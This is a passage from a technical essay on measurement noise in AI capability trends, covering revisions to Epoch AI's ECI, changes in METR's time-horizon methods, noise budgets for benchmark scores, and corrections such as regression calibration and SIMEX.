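Each refit of the ECI can move old scores, and Epoch AI may also revisit the two models that fix the scale. Epoch launched the index with nearly 40 benchmarks, and its *Included benchmarks* lists 59. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 8 July that seven newly added benchmarks fed into the index. Epoch also corrects old tests. It found errors in 43% of the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and now uses only the second version for models with scores on both.

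Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how much this can matter. ProPakistani reported that month that the model had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by one point to rank first in the ECI. It had lost first place by July and regained it by September.

| Version of the ECI | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026, as reported in the press | 161 | 160 |
| July 2026 | 161.00 (158.16 to 169.22) | 161.29 (158.43 to 170.30) |
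| 1 September 2026 | 162.48 (159.33 to 165.76) | 161.71 (158.95 to 164.88) |

A series of record-setting models would include Claude Fable 5 in June, drop it in July and restore it in September. Subtracting GPT-5.5 Pro's June score from Claude Fable 5's September score gives a gain of about 2.5 points. Taking both scores from the September table gives a gain of 0.77 points, and taking both from the July table gives a loss of 0.29.

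Revisions also affect the four steps whose uneven pace seemed odd. The next table compares these steps in Epoch AI's December 2025 and September 2026 data, with paces calculated from the scores and release dates in each dataset.

| Step | Gain, December 2025 | Gain, September 2026 | Points per year, December 2025 | Points per year, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to o1 | 5.85 | 6.03 | 22 | 23 |
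| o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.75 | 1.96 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 | 2.73 | 2.43 | 142 | 55 |
| o3 to o3-pro | 1.99 | 0.45 | 13 | 3 |

The older December data show no slump after o3, because o3-pro advanced at almost exactly the trend rate. The step to o3 is also much faster in those data, mainly because they date Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April 2025 rather than 31 March, which shortens the gap before o3 from 16 days to 7. The apparent stall in the spring of 2025 is therefore present in only one version of the index.

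Most revisions are smaller. Between the two versions, the scores of the seven record-setting models from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro changed by an average of 0.5 points up or down, excluding GPT-5 because Epoch fixes its score. That is still nearly two weeks of progress at the current trend, and more than the gain from o3 to o3-pro in the September data.

All scores and release dates in a series should therefore come from a single version of the index, and the analyst should note when Epoch published that version. Older versions still show what people could have known at the time and how far later results tend to move an estimate. However, revisions do not capture all of the noise, because successive versions reuse most of the same test results.

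### New tests and more reasoning effort

The way an index measures models sometimes changes, and a score from the new version cannot extend the old series without accounting for the change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own index of AI models, gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June 2026. A week later, the company introduced version 4.1 of the index. Its most heavily weighted test, GDPval-AA, had a new human baseline, different AI judges and a limit of 250 turns instead of 100.

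If the old scores are still needed, the analyst can add the change to the measurement equation:

y(t) = μ(t) + b × s(t) + ε(t)

Here s(t) is 0 for scores from the old test suite and 1 for scores from the new one, and b is the shift in scores caused by changing suites. We can estimate b from models scored on both suites, because their capability is the same each time. Without such models, we couldn't distinguish b from a jump in capability that happened when the suite changed.

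Even with some overlap, the estimate can be poor. METR's software change in January 2026 raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon by 34% and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 7%. On a logarithmic scale, these two models give an average shift of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.18, which is compatible with no shift. When METR changed both its software and its tasks, the time horizons of old and recent models tended to move in opposite directions, so the estimated shift also has to vary with capability.

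Reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model may use before answering, causes a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, the ECI combines a model's effort settings by keeping the highest score on each benchmark. This is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do, and it partly does, because higher effort often produces better answers. But it also selects lucky results, just as a record-setting series does. If three settings performed equally well on a benchmark, the highest of their scores would be too high by 0.85 noise standard deviations on average. Only models with several effort settings get this advantage.

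In an earlier Epoch AI table, which scored each setting separately, GPT-5 mini had a score of 141.96 at medium effort. In Epoch AI's July 2026 data, it has a single score of 145.83 for medium and high effort. Joining the two scores in one series would show a gain of 3.9 points, more than three months of progress, for a model that had not changed.

A gain from extra effort counts as true change if the analyst wants to know the best result that users can obtain at any effort setting. If the question is how much the models themselves improved, the analyst should hold effort constant or give it its own term in the measurement equation. Matching the setting names may not hold effort constant, because "high" can mean different amounts of computation for different models.

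## Measuring the size and shape of evaluation noise

Every method for separating noise from true change needs a value for *r*, the variance of measurement noise. In theory, an analyst can estimate *r* from the score series, because the covariance of neighbouring changes is −*r*. In practice, an analyst can barely distinguish noise from irregular progress in a short series. Suppose *q* and *r* both equal 1 and the series has 12 changes, as in Epoch AI's current trend. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, chooses the values that make the data most probable. Its estimates would have standard errors (the typical size of the error) of about 0.8 for *r* and about 0.95 for *q*. These figures come from a large-sample formula, so the real errors could be larger. Reducing the standard error of *r* to 0.2 would take nearly 200 changes.

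A single evaluation contains much more information about noise because it usually consists of hundreds of separate answers. Analysts should therefore estimate r from evaluation data and treat it as known in the trend model. In the example, this lowers the standard error of q only to about 0.8, because there are still just 12 changes. But it establishes how large each score's error could plausibly be, and it lets the model treat some scores as noisier than others.

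### A noise budget

How noisy a score is depends on what the analyst wants to learn from it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all the similar questions it could have contained. Capability estimates concern the wider set, so the choice of questions adds noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population.

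A model may pass a question in one run and fail it in the next, so it has a pass probability for each question. Let B be the variance of these probabilities between questions, and W the average variance of a single result around its question's pass probability. For N independent questions with K runs each, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the variance of the average score, which in this notation is

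r = (B + W/K) / N

With one run per question, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy, so the standard error is the usual √(p(1 − p)/N). Extra runs shrink only W/K, so they cannot bring r below B/N. To reduce r further, the evaluator has to add questions.

The full budget has three more parts. In the table, m is the number of questions in each group of related questions, and c is the correlation between pass probabilities within a group. P is the variance of the score across equally valid prompts and test software, and V is the number of these set-ups the evaluator averages over.

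| Source of noise | Contribution to the variance of a score | What repeated runs reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | B/N | Nothing |
| Related questions | Multiplies B/N by 1 + (m − 1)c | Nothing |
| Run-to-run variation | W/(NK) | Its size |
| Prompts and test software | P/V | Nothing, unless the set-up varies between runs |
| Errors shared by all models | No general formula | Nothing |

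**Choice of questions.** *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions, on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. This difference would not show that the second model is better, even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question. With another 100 questions of the same kind, each model's number of correct answers would typically change by about 5.

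**Related questions.** Several questions may draw on the same fact or require the same trick, so a model tends to pass or fail them together. If 100 questions form 20 groups of five, and the correlation c between questions in the same group is 0.5, the variance from question sampling triples and the test is only as informative as one with 33 independent questions. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and estimated how many independent groups each test contained. On four tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, the number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the estimated number of independent ones. Standard errors based on the number of prompts would therefore be too small by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.4. These results come from only two small models, so the factors may not carry over to tests of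 frontier capability.

**Run-to-run variation.** Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. Even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%, because about 80% of the problems gave the same result all five times. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent questions would make its interval about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

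Chance can matter more when models work as agents, taking many steps to complete a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times per set-up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. Some variation remained even when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. In one set-up, about 37% of tasks would have mixed results over five runs, compared with 20% of the LeetCode problems.

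Dividing the square of each standard deviation by p(1 − p)/N gives the share of the noise that comes from the runs. For Devstral 2, which solved 63.5% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, runs account for about a quarter of the variance of a single-run score, close to the median share on LeetCode. For Qwen3-32B, which solved 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, they account for about half. Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent.

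W is hard to estimate from only a few runs. A question that a model passed five times out of five may well have a pass probability below 1, even though the observed variance is zero. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) starts by assuming that all pass probabilities are equally likely. After s passes in K runs, the estimated probability m̂ is (s + 1)/(K + 2), and its variance is m̂(1 − m̂)/(K + 3). Five passes out of five then give an estimate of 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.12. This method overstates the noise on a benchmark where most results never vary. If each of the 100 questions always had the same result, the formula would still give a standard error of 1.2 points from five runs.

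Kher, Wu and colleagues use the same kind of estimate to decide which question to run next (*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, 2026). On two agentic benchmarks, counting the tasks that an agent completes reliably took 43–44% fewer runs when they concentrated runs on the most uncertain tasks. Like Hariri and colleagues, they treat the set of questions as fixed, so their intervals leave out B.

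**Prompts and test software.** Adding questions or repeating runs in the same set-up does not reduce this part of the noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found in simulations that ordinary 95% intervals therefore contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew. The size of P depends heavily on the test. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and differences between questions caused about 80% of the score's variance. On a safety benchmark that uses AI judges, the judges and their interactions with questions and prompts caused 73% of the variance, while prompt wording alone caused less than 0.5%.

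*Brittlebench* (2026) also separates question difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation. Messing cites its finding that rewordings that preserve meaning explain nearly half the variance in performance. However, the experiment used only one run for each question and wording, so its estimate of prompt sensitivity includes any run-to-run variation. A rewording can change many individual answers while barely changing the average, which may explain why prompts had so little effect on the MMLU score.

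The scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can matter much more. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. An analyst can keep this difference out of a trend by using the same scaffold for every model, but the trend then describes progress only with that scaffold, which may suit some models better than others.

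A wrong answer key or a mistaken human completion time is a shared error, affecting every model that takes the test. Repeated runs cannot reveal such an error because it is the same in every run. Finding it requires an independent check, such as an audit of the questions, new human timings or a comparison with another benchmark.

### Noise near the top of a benchmark

In percentage points, scores become more precise as they approach 100%. This is misleading, because raw percentages bunch up near the top. Analysts often use the *logit* scale instead, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). To convert a small error in p to this scale, one divides it by p(1 − p). The standard error then becomes

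standard error of the logit = 1 / √(N p(1 − p))

The table applies both formulas to a test of 100 independent questions with one run each.

| Accuracy | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As the score rises from 50% to 95%, its standard error falls by more than half in percentage points but more than doubles in logits. A single value of r for the whole series would therefore be wrong on either scale.

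The shape of the noise also changes near the top of a benchmark, where a lucky score raises the logit more than an equally unlucky score lowers it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95%. If it gets 98 of 100 questions right, its logit is 0.95 too high, but if it gets 92 right, its logit is only 0.50 too low. Noise in this range is therefore especially likely to resemble an upward jump.

A benchmark measures capability well only within a certain range. The ECI relates capability to the expected score on each benchmark by an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Dividing the noise in a score by the slope of the curve gives the resulting error in capability. In one calculation with Epoch's public code, a score of 50% on the private questions of FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95%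 corresponds to 176 ± 4.

The error grows by a factor of 5.3 in this calculation but only 2.3 in the table, because the calculation adds noise with the same standard deviation at every score, whereas the table's noise falls from 5 points to 2.2. If FrontierMath's noise fell in the same proportion, a score of 95% would determine the ECI to within about 1.7 points. Actual scores scatter less near the ends of the curves, so 4 points is probably too pessimistic. However, 1.7 may be too optimistic, because the calculation estimates noise from the scatter of models around the curve, which reflects both question sampling and how good each model is at mathematics compared with other subjects.

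METR's time horizon estimates similarly became less precise as models approached the limit of its tasks. According to METR, the 95% intervals historically extended by a factor of about 2 in each direction. Claude Opus 4.5's interval extends by a factor of 2.7 below the estimate and 4.2 above it. If the noise is roughly normal on a natural logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is the width of the 95% interval on that scale divided by 3.92. This gives 0.35 for the historical intervals and 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the noise variance roughly tripled. At a doubling time of 131 days, a standard deviation of 0.62 corresponds to nearly four months of progress.

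When a model is near the limit of what a suite can measure, a few tasks can greatly change its estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the suite that METR introduced in January 2026. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public AI research tasks. METR also tried counting every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, despite the added successes, because the fitted curve became steeper. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the far end of the curve.

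### Noise in human task times

A time horizon also depends on how long humans need for each task, and these times are noisy too. METR estimated this noise from tasks that more than one person had completed under timed conditions. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a lognormal random factor.

The natural logarithm of a single timed attempt has a standard deviation of 0.78, so about 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length. Averaging n successful attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.78/√n, or 0.39 for four. METR also compared researchers' estimates of task length, some made with an expert's help, with timed attempts at the same tasks. It found a standard deviation of 1.05, so about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The variance of an estimate is thus about 1.8 times that of a single timed attempt.

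METR's analyst considered the lognormal model a reasonable fit. The plots comparing the errors with a normal distribution were "passable", and the size of the errors did not clearly differ between tasks. An independent reanalysis of the individual timed runs found much heavier tails, with an excess kurtosis of 8.2 on the logarithmic scale. The errors were also skewed, with the most extreme coming mainly from people who took far longer than usual. In the reanalysis, the Student-t distribution best predicted runs left out of the fit, scoring −1097.5 against −1164.9 for the lognormal and −1219.3 for the Weibull (higher is better).

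These findings are compatible, because a normal curve can fit most of the errors well but not the few that determine the kurtosis. The choice of distribution affects how often we should expect very large errors. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.78, a person's time is wrong by more than a factor of ten about once in 320 attempts. Under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, this happens about once in 80 attempts.

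These heavy tails only partly carry over to the time horizons, because averaging n independent errors divides their excess kurtosis by n. Averaging reduces them least for the most capable models, whose horizons depend on a few long tasks. Most of the longer tasks also have no timed attempts, so METR has to rely on the noisier estimates of their length. Errors in task lengths can bias the horizons as well as add noise, and METR estimated that bias with a simulation method called SIMEX.

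### Estimating several sources together

Hierarchical models can estimate several components of evaluation noise from the same data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents one such framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It treats each answer as a pass or a fail and models the logit of the pass probability using effects for the AI model, the subject area and the benchmark. The framework assumes that the effects at each level come from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. It pulls effects based on little data towards the average of similar effects.

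Luettgau and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model's estimated accuracy was 47% in coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% in reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give an accuracy of about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was instead midway between the two areas.

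The usual standard-error formula gives 95% intervals of 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as the hierarchical model's intervals. With thousands of questions, the hierarchical model therefore adds little to the precision of the estimate for each area. Luettgau and colleagues describe the ordinary standard errors as much narrower than the hierarchical intervals, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval, which should be about twice as wide.

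Hierarchical modeling should help more when data are scarce. The project's follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related results. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort improves performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates.

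These statistical models can also show what kind of noise a test has. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work with 22 AI models, compares a set of questions about simple tables with a set about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of the AI models averaged about 83% on both sets. Their performance varied more from question to question on the table set, but they were more consistent when they answered the same table question again. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the noise more on the logic questions.

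### Giving each score its own noise variance

With question-level results, an analyst can build up r for each score in five steps.

1. Resample the groups of related questions, then the questions within each group, then the runs, and recalculate the score each time. The variance of these scores covers the first three rows of the budget.
2. Run a sample of questions with several equally valid prompts and scaffolds, and add P/V. If only one set-up is available, report the result as specific to that set-up.
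3. Carry out the resampling on the scale of the trend model, such as logits, ECI points or the logarithm of the time horizon.
4. Check the shape of the resampled scores. If they are clearly lopsided or heavy-tailed, keep the whole set instead of summarising it by its variance.
5. Use the same resampled questions for every model, and calculate how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

If only a score p and the number of questions N are available, p(1 − p)/N is a starting estimate of the noise variance. If the questions come in related groups of m, with correlation c within each group, the analyst multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)c. Dividing by (p(1 − p))² converts the variance to the logit scale. If there is a published interval, the analyst can calculate the standard deviation from its width. Dividing the widths of Epoch's 90% intervals by 3.29 gives standard deviations of 1.42 ECI points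 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.96 for o3, so their noise variances are about 2.0 and 0.9. An interval covers only the sources of noise that its makers included, so the analyst has to add the rest.

The correlations from the fifth step matter because several models share part of their error. Suppose a score's noise consists of a shared error with variance s and a separate error with variance u, so that r = s + u. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the shared error, so the noise in the difference has variance 2u instead of 2r.

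Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the variance of the difference between two similar scores is usually close to the variance of one score, so s and u are about equal. On 100 questions at 50% accuracy, each score then has a standard error of 5 points, and so does the difference between them. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 7.1 points.

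Much of the shared error comes from the choice of questions, because similar models tend to fail the same ones. Run-to-run variation is independent across models, so repeated runs improve comparisons more than individual scores. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models at 50% accuracy, ignoring that they answered the same problems gives a standard error of about 6 points for the difference between them. Comparing them problem by problem reduces it to 4 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to 1 or 2 points.

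In a trend model, u is therefore the right noise variance for each score, and the shared error can be modeled as one unknown constant added to the whole series. Using s + u for each score would overstate the noise in changes between scores, so the trend model could attribute a real jump to noise. For a claim about an absolute level, such as whether an AI model's time horizon exceeds eight hours, the analyst has to add s back.

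This treatment works only when the shared error affects all the models about equally. An error in the length of a ten-hour task matters for a model with a horizon near ten hours but hardly matters for one with a horizon of ten minutes. METR says the correlation between models makes its comparisons somewhat more precise than the individual intervals suggest. But it resamples the tasks separately for each model, so the published intervals do not show how much of the error two models share. To measure this, an analyst has to repeat the calculation with the same resampled tasks for both models.

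## Correcting for error in an explanatory variable

The effect of measurement noise on a regression depends on which variable contains it. When an analyst fits a trend to scores by release date, the noise is in the outcome, which makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. Noise in an explanatory variable usually makes the slope too shallow, and adding more data does not correct this. This problem arises when METR relates success rates to noisy task lengths, and when economists relate prices to estimated capability.

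### How noise flattens a slope

Suppose capability rises by 14 ECI points a year, and an analyst fits a line to the scores of 13 models released at equal intervals over 635 days, the length of Epoch AI's current trend. Each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the slope is this standard deviation divided by √S, where S is the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and their average. Here S is 3.82 squared years, so the standard error is 1/1.95, or 0.51 points a year. Doubling the noise would double the standard error to 1.02. In either case, the estimated slope would average 14 over many repetitions, as long as the errors average zero at every date.

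Now suppose that capability is the explanatory variable. Four imaginary models attempt 100 office tasks, and each extra ECI point of true capability lets a model complete two more. Each model's measured capability is 5 points too high or too low.

| Model | True capability | Measured capability | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 135 | 20 |
| B | 140 | 145 | 20 |
| C | 150 | 145 | 40 |
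| D | 150 | 155 | 40 |

Fitting the line to measured capability instead of true capability reduces its slope from 2 tasks per point to 1. Model D's high measurement is partly luck, so D completes fewer tasks than a model with a true capability of 155 would. If the noise were in the task counts instead, and the models completed 10, 30, 30 and 50 tasks, the slope on true capability would still be 2.

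Statisticians call this flattening *attenuation*. In a simple regression,

estimated slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + r)

where var(x) is the variance of the true explanatory variable and r is the variance of its noise. The ratio is the variable's *reliability*. In the example, var(x) and r are both 25, so the reliability is 0.5 and the slope halves.

The formula assumes what *Regression dilution bias* calls classical, non-differential error. The errors must be unrelated to the true values and to the errors in the outcome, and the measured value must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the true value contains. *Why ability point estimates can be pointless* points out that the slope can also be too steep if these conditions don't hold. This could happen if an analyst calculated both variables from the same benchmark results, because a lucky result would then raise both.

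The effect of noise depends on how widely true capability varies across the sample. With r = 1, a sample of models whose true capability has a standard deviation of 10 ECI points has a reliability of 0.99. Among close competitors with a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is only 0.5. Errors in release dates are negligible because they are small relative to the spread of the dates. Epoch AI has given two dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro that are 9 days apart, but even errors with a standard deviation of 9 days would flatten the 13-model trend by only about 0.2%.

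If the regression includes other variables, only the variation in x that they do not explain counts towards var(x). *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) simulated the relation between blood pressure and a blood marker of kidney function, adjusting for age. When age explained most of the differences in blood pressure, the slope shrank to 62.5% of its true value, even though the measurements appeared to have a reliability of 0.98. A regression that controls for release date has the same problem, because the date explains much of the variation in capability but none of the noise.

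### Regression calibration

*Regression calibration* replaces each noisy value with the best estimate of the true one.

1. Estimate r from repeated evaluations or other outside evidence.
2. Subtract r from the variance of the measured values to estimate var(x). In the example, this is 50 − 25 = 25.
3. Calculate the reliability, R = var(x) / (var(x) + r).
4. Replace each measured value with the mean plus R times its distance from the mean.
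5. Fit the regression to the new values.

The four measured capabilities become 140, 145, 145 and 150, and the slope is again 2. If every measurement has the same noise variance, dividing the original slope by R gives the same slope. If the variances differ, each model has its own R, so the method pulls the least precise measurements furthest towards the mean.

Calibration requires classical errors and a good estimate of r. The expected true value must also be a linear function of the measured value, which it is if capability and noise are both normally distributed. The correction is only approximate in logistic regression.

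Correcting the bias makes the estimate less precise. Nab and Groenwold applied the method to real blood-pressure readings with a reliability of 0.6. The estimated effect of 10 mmHg on the kidney marker rose from 1.18 to 2.04 units, but its 95% interval widened from 0.14 to 2.23 before correction to 0.22 to 4.23 after it. In small samples, the loss of precision can outweigh the reduction in bias. In a simulation with 125 people and a weak relation between the variables, the average squared error was 0.026 with calibration and 0.015 without correction. With only a dozen AI models, correction could therefore make an analyst's estimate less accurate unless the relation is strong.

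When r is uncertain, Nab and Groenwold recommend repeating the correction over a range of plausible values. Assuming a noise variance between 37 and 59 for the blood-pressure readings gave calibrated effects between 1.75 and 2.38.

### SIMEX

*SIMEX*, short for simulation-extrapolation, finds out what noise does to an estimate by adding more of it. Hardin, Schmiediche and Carroll (2003), in *The simulation extrapolation method for fitting generalized linear models*, describe steps that amount to the following:

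1. Fit the model to the data as they are.
2. Add random errors with variance λr to the noisy variable, fit the model again, and average the results over many repetitions. Typical values of λ are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. Fit a curve to the average estimates as a function of λ.
4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the total noise variance, (1 + λ)r, is zero.

SIMEX needs no formula for the bias, so an analyst can use it with almost any model. Its weak point is the extrapolation. In a large sample with the same variances as the four-model example, the average slope would be 2/(2 + λ), which falls from 1 to 0.5 as λ rises from 0 to 2. The true slope is 2. The table shows the slope that different curves, fitted at the five values of λ from 0 to 2, would predict for λ = −1.

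| Curve | Estimated slope without noise |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.20 |
| Exponential, starting at the uncorrected slope | 1.44 |
| Quadratic | 1.49 |
| a + b/(c + λ) | 2.00 |

All four curves correct in the right direction, but only the last has the right shape. Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, explain that the quadratic, a common default, tends to correct too little because the true curve often bends more sharply as λ approaches −1, while a quadratic bends at a constant rate. An exponential is exactly right in one of their examples, which estimates e raised to the power of an unknown mean from noisy readings. Even there, the result is unbiased only if the noise is normal and its variance is known.

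*Extrapolation Estimation for Nonparametric Regression with Measurement Error* (2021) argues that the true extrapolation function in SIMEX is never known and that the curves analysts usually choose are approximations. The resulting bias can be large. Across Nab and Groenwold's simulations, the median bias was −19% for SIMEX and 0.8% for regression calibration, and the 95% intervals from SIMEX contained the true value only 85% of the time. SIMEX is therefore most useful where regression calibration has no simple formula.

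### Plausible values

Educational researchers often use *plausible values*, which are random draws from the range of abilities that a person might have. International tests such as PISA give each student only a small part of the question pool, so the individual scores are very noisy. To apply the method to AI models, an analyst would:

1. Estimate a probability distribution for each model's true capability from its scores and other relevant information.
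2. Draw one value per model, giving one complete dataset, and repeat this perhaps 20 times.
3. Fit the regression separately to each dataset.
4. Average the slopes. The variance of the result is the average squared standard error plus (1 + 1/M) times the variance of the slopes, where M is the number of datasets.

Other information matters because the same score can mean different things in different groups. In *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy imagine basketball players from two schools with average free-throw success rates of 50% and 70%. Among simulated players who scored on 6 of 10 throws, the average long-term success rate was 52.4% at the weaker school and 66.5% at the stronger one. They also warn against averaging each person's draws before the analysis. In the four-model example, averaging would give the calibrated values, whose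 variance is 12.5 instead of the true 25, so the models would look more alike than they are.

The information used for the draws has to include the outcome of the later regression. If an analyst draws the four capabilities from the measurements alone, each draw is a calibrated value plus random scatter with a variance of 12.5. The draws have the correct total variance of 25, but half of it is scatter unrelated to the tasks completed. The slope on the draws therefore averages 2 × 12.5/25 = 1, no better than with no correction.

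Draws from a flat prior, like the one in Epoch AI's index, are worse because they scatter with a variance of 25 around the uncorrected measurements. Those measurements already have a variance of 50, so the slope falls to 1 × 50/75 = 0.67.

The analyst estimates capability and its relation to the outcome together, so including the outcome does not assume a relation that is absent. If the outcome contains no information about capability, it will on average have no influence on the draws. If the two are related, a model that completed 40 tasks is more likely to receive a high capability value than one with the same score that completed 20. An unobserved capability is a missing value of an explanatory variable, and *Outcome-sensitive multiple imputation* (Kontopantelis, White and colleagues, 2017) treats it as established that analysts should use the outcome when filling in such values.

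### METR's correction for noisy task lengths

For METR's time horizons, the explanatory variable is the human time for each task, and noise in it should flatten the curve that relates task length to success. For a model that succeeds on most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which raises the 50% horizon, but falls below 80% at a shorter one, which lowers the 80% horizon. METR expects the same biases for a related reason. The longest estimated task times are probably too high, just as record-setting scores tend to be.

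In March 2026, METR used SIMEX to estimate the size of these biases. Based on its estimates of the noise in task lengths, it multiplied the lengths by additional lognormal errors, creating 200 simulated datasets for each noise level λ, and refitted the horizons. The shortest tasks, which humans had timed in a different way, kept their original lengths because they hardly affect the results. METR then fitted the curve

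horizon with added noise / original horizon = exp(bλ)

and set λ to −1, which gives a corrected horizon of the original times exp(−b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that b is about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would raise the fitted horizon by about 57%. Individual simulations varied widely around the average. At about the level of noise already in the data, the middle 95% ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

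METR repeated the analysis with other curves. The fixed-slope version gives every AI model's curve the same steepness, and the reliability-ceiling version caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, even on trivial tasks. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, and LOESS fits a separate line to the data around each point without assuming an overall shape.

| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Corrected 80% horizon | Corrected 50% horizon, private tasks only |
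|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
| Logistic with fixed slope | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |
| LOESS | No result | 1 h 23 min (+23%) | No result |

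LOESS gave no 50% horizon because some of the curves fitted to noisier data never fell to 50%. The other four methods agree much better after the correction. Their uncorrected horizons, calculated back from the percentages, ranged from about 8.4 to 12 hours, and their corrected horizons ranged from 6.8 to 7.9 hours.

The fixed-slope result suggests that noise affects the standard estimate mainly by flattening Opus 4.6's own curve. When the slope also depended on the other models, the correction was only 6%. This version also made the best predictions for groups of tasks that METR left out of the fit. Choosing it would have brought the 50% horizon close to the corrected value without SIMEX.

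METR's correction for noise in task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The noise could make recent progress look faster than it was, because it raises only the newest points on the trend. At a doubling time of 131 days, the correction for Opus 4.6 equals about 85 days of progress.

The analyst who did the work warned against relying on the exact numbers, because SIMEX extrapolates to a noise level where there are no data, and both the amount and the form of the noise are uncertain. METR also assumed lognormal errors, but the independent reanalysis found heavy tails in the human times, which adds to this doubt. METR roughly estimated that the correction could lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40% under the standard model, but it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60% for frontier models. A simpler check, capping every task length at 8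 hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of this, and hopes to model the noise directly with Bayesian methods.

### Capability as a noisy variable in a price index

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, faced the same problem in measuring how fast the price of AI falls. Companies often release a better model at about the same price as the one it replaces. A *matched-model index*, which follows the price of each existing model, misses this improvement. Zhu instead built a *hedonic index*, which estimates how prices change when quality stays the same. It combines 21,024 posted prices with capability estimates based on 4,605 benchmark scores, using the regression

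log price = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

The month effects measure the price at constant capability. Their change equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. If noise in the capability estimates makes β too small, the index subtracts too little for improvements in capability and understates the fall in price.

Zhu compared plausible values, regression calibration and no correction as ways of handling this noise, and ran each one on two versions of the capability scale. The versions differ in their *anchors*, the benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones. The rates in the table are annual falls in log price per token (a short piece of text) from January 2025 to July 2026, with 95% intervals.

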